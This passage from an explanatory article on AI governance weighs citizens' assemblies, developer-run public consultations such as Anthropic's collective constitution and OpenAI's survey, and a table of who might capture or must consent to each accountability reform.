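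Whoever wrote a binding assembly's question and chose its experts could sway its decision. The assembly might also be slow. If the length of tasks AI models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would quadruple by the time an eight-month assembly voted. An assembly would therefore be better at setting lasting rules, such as who must approve a dangerous model, than at judging each model in turn.

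### When developers ask for the public's views

AI developers have already consulted the public in somewhat similar ways. In 2023 Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants suggested 1,127 principles and cast 38,252 votes on them. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the most popular ones and found that it was less biased than, and about as capable as, a model trained on the company's own principles.

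Anthropic kept its own principles for the models it sold. It later added one principle from the exercise, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and compared their preferences with its written rules for how its models should behave. It found that the preferences and rules largely agreed, and it changed some of the rules where they didn't.

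These exercises improved the companies' products and probably made them more popular. But each company chose the questions and decided which answers to accept, and participants could do nothing if it ignored them, so in Bovens' terms the exercises were consultation rather than accountability. The questions were also about how a chatbot should talk. A developer can compromise on that more easily than on who controls the company or whether it should build a more powerful model.

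A company could give the public more power without holding an election. Anthropic, for example, could have promised to adopt any principle that 80% of participants supported, or explain publicly why it would not. A contract or law would have to make that promise enforceable, since a company can drop a voluntary one, as Google did with its pledge not to use AI for weapons.

### Capture and consent

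Michels would expect a small group to take over most of these reforms. The table shows who that might be, and who must agree to each reform before it can begin.

| Proposal | Who might capture it | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Developers that choose and pay them | The developer's, unless a law requires them |
| Pooled user reports | The administrator, or groups that submit false reports | Only the administrator's and the users', if an outsider runs it |
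| Data strikes and coordinated data | A few organisers | Only the participants' |
| Portability and interoperability | Large companies that help write the standards | Legislators' or regulators' |
| Public or co-operative alternatives | Officials or managers | That of voters, members or other funders |
| Open global investment | Founders and wealthy investors | Founders' and governments' |
| Seats on the board | Leaders who influence the elections | Founders', unless a law requires them |
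| Binding citizens' assemblies | Whoever sets the question and picks the experts | Legislators' |

Coordinated changes to data are unusually easy for a few people to abuse. If 0.01% of the data is enough to change a model, 0.01% of users can change it against everyone else's wishes. An assembly chosen at random is harder to capture from within, because nobody can campaign for a seat and members leave when its work is done.

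The reforms that people can start by themselves put the least pressure on leaders. A nonprofit could open a website for reports about ChatGPT without asking OpenAI, but OpenAI could ignore the findings. Board seats and binding assemblies would put direct pressure on leaders, but they would need a law or the consent of founders who have the votes to refuse. To pass such a law, politicians would have to resist the industry's political spending, and they would have to give up some of their own power if the law gave an assembly the final decision.

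Large buyers could avoid some of these difficulties. Governments could use their purchasing to promote competition, as proposed in the article on antimonopoly rules, and a health service or school system could refuse to buy from any developer that would not accept evaluators chosen by someone else. The developer could still turn down the contract, as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but OpenAI and Google accepted similar terms.
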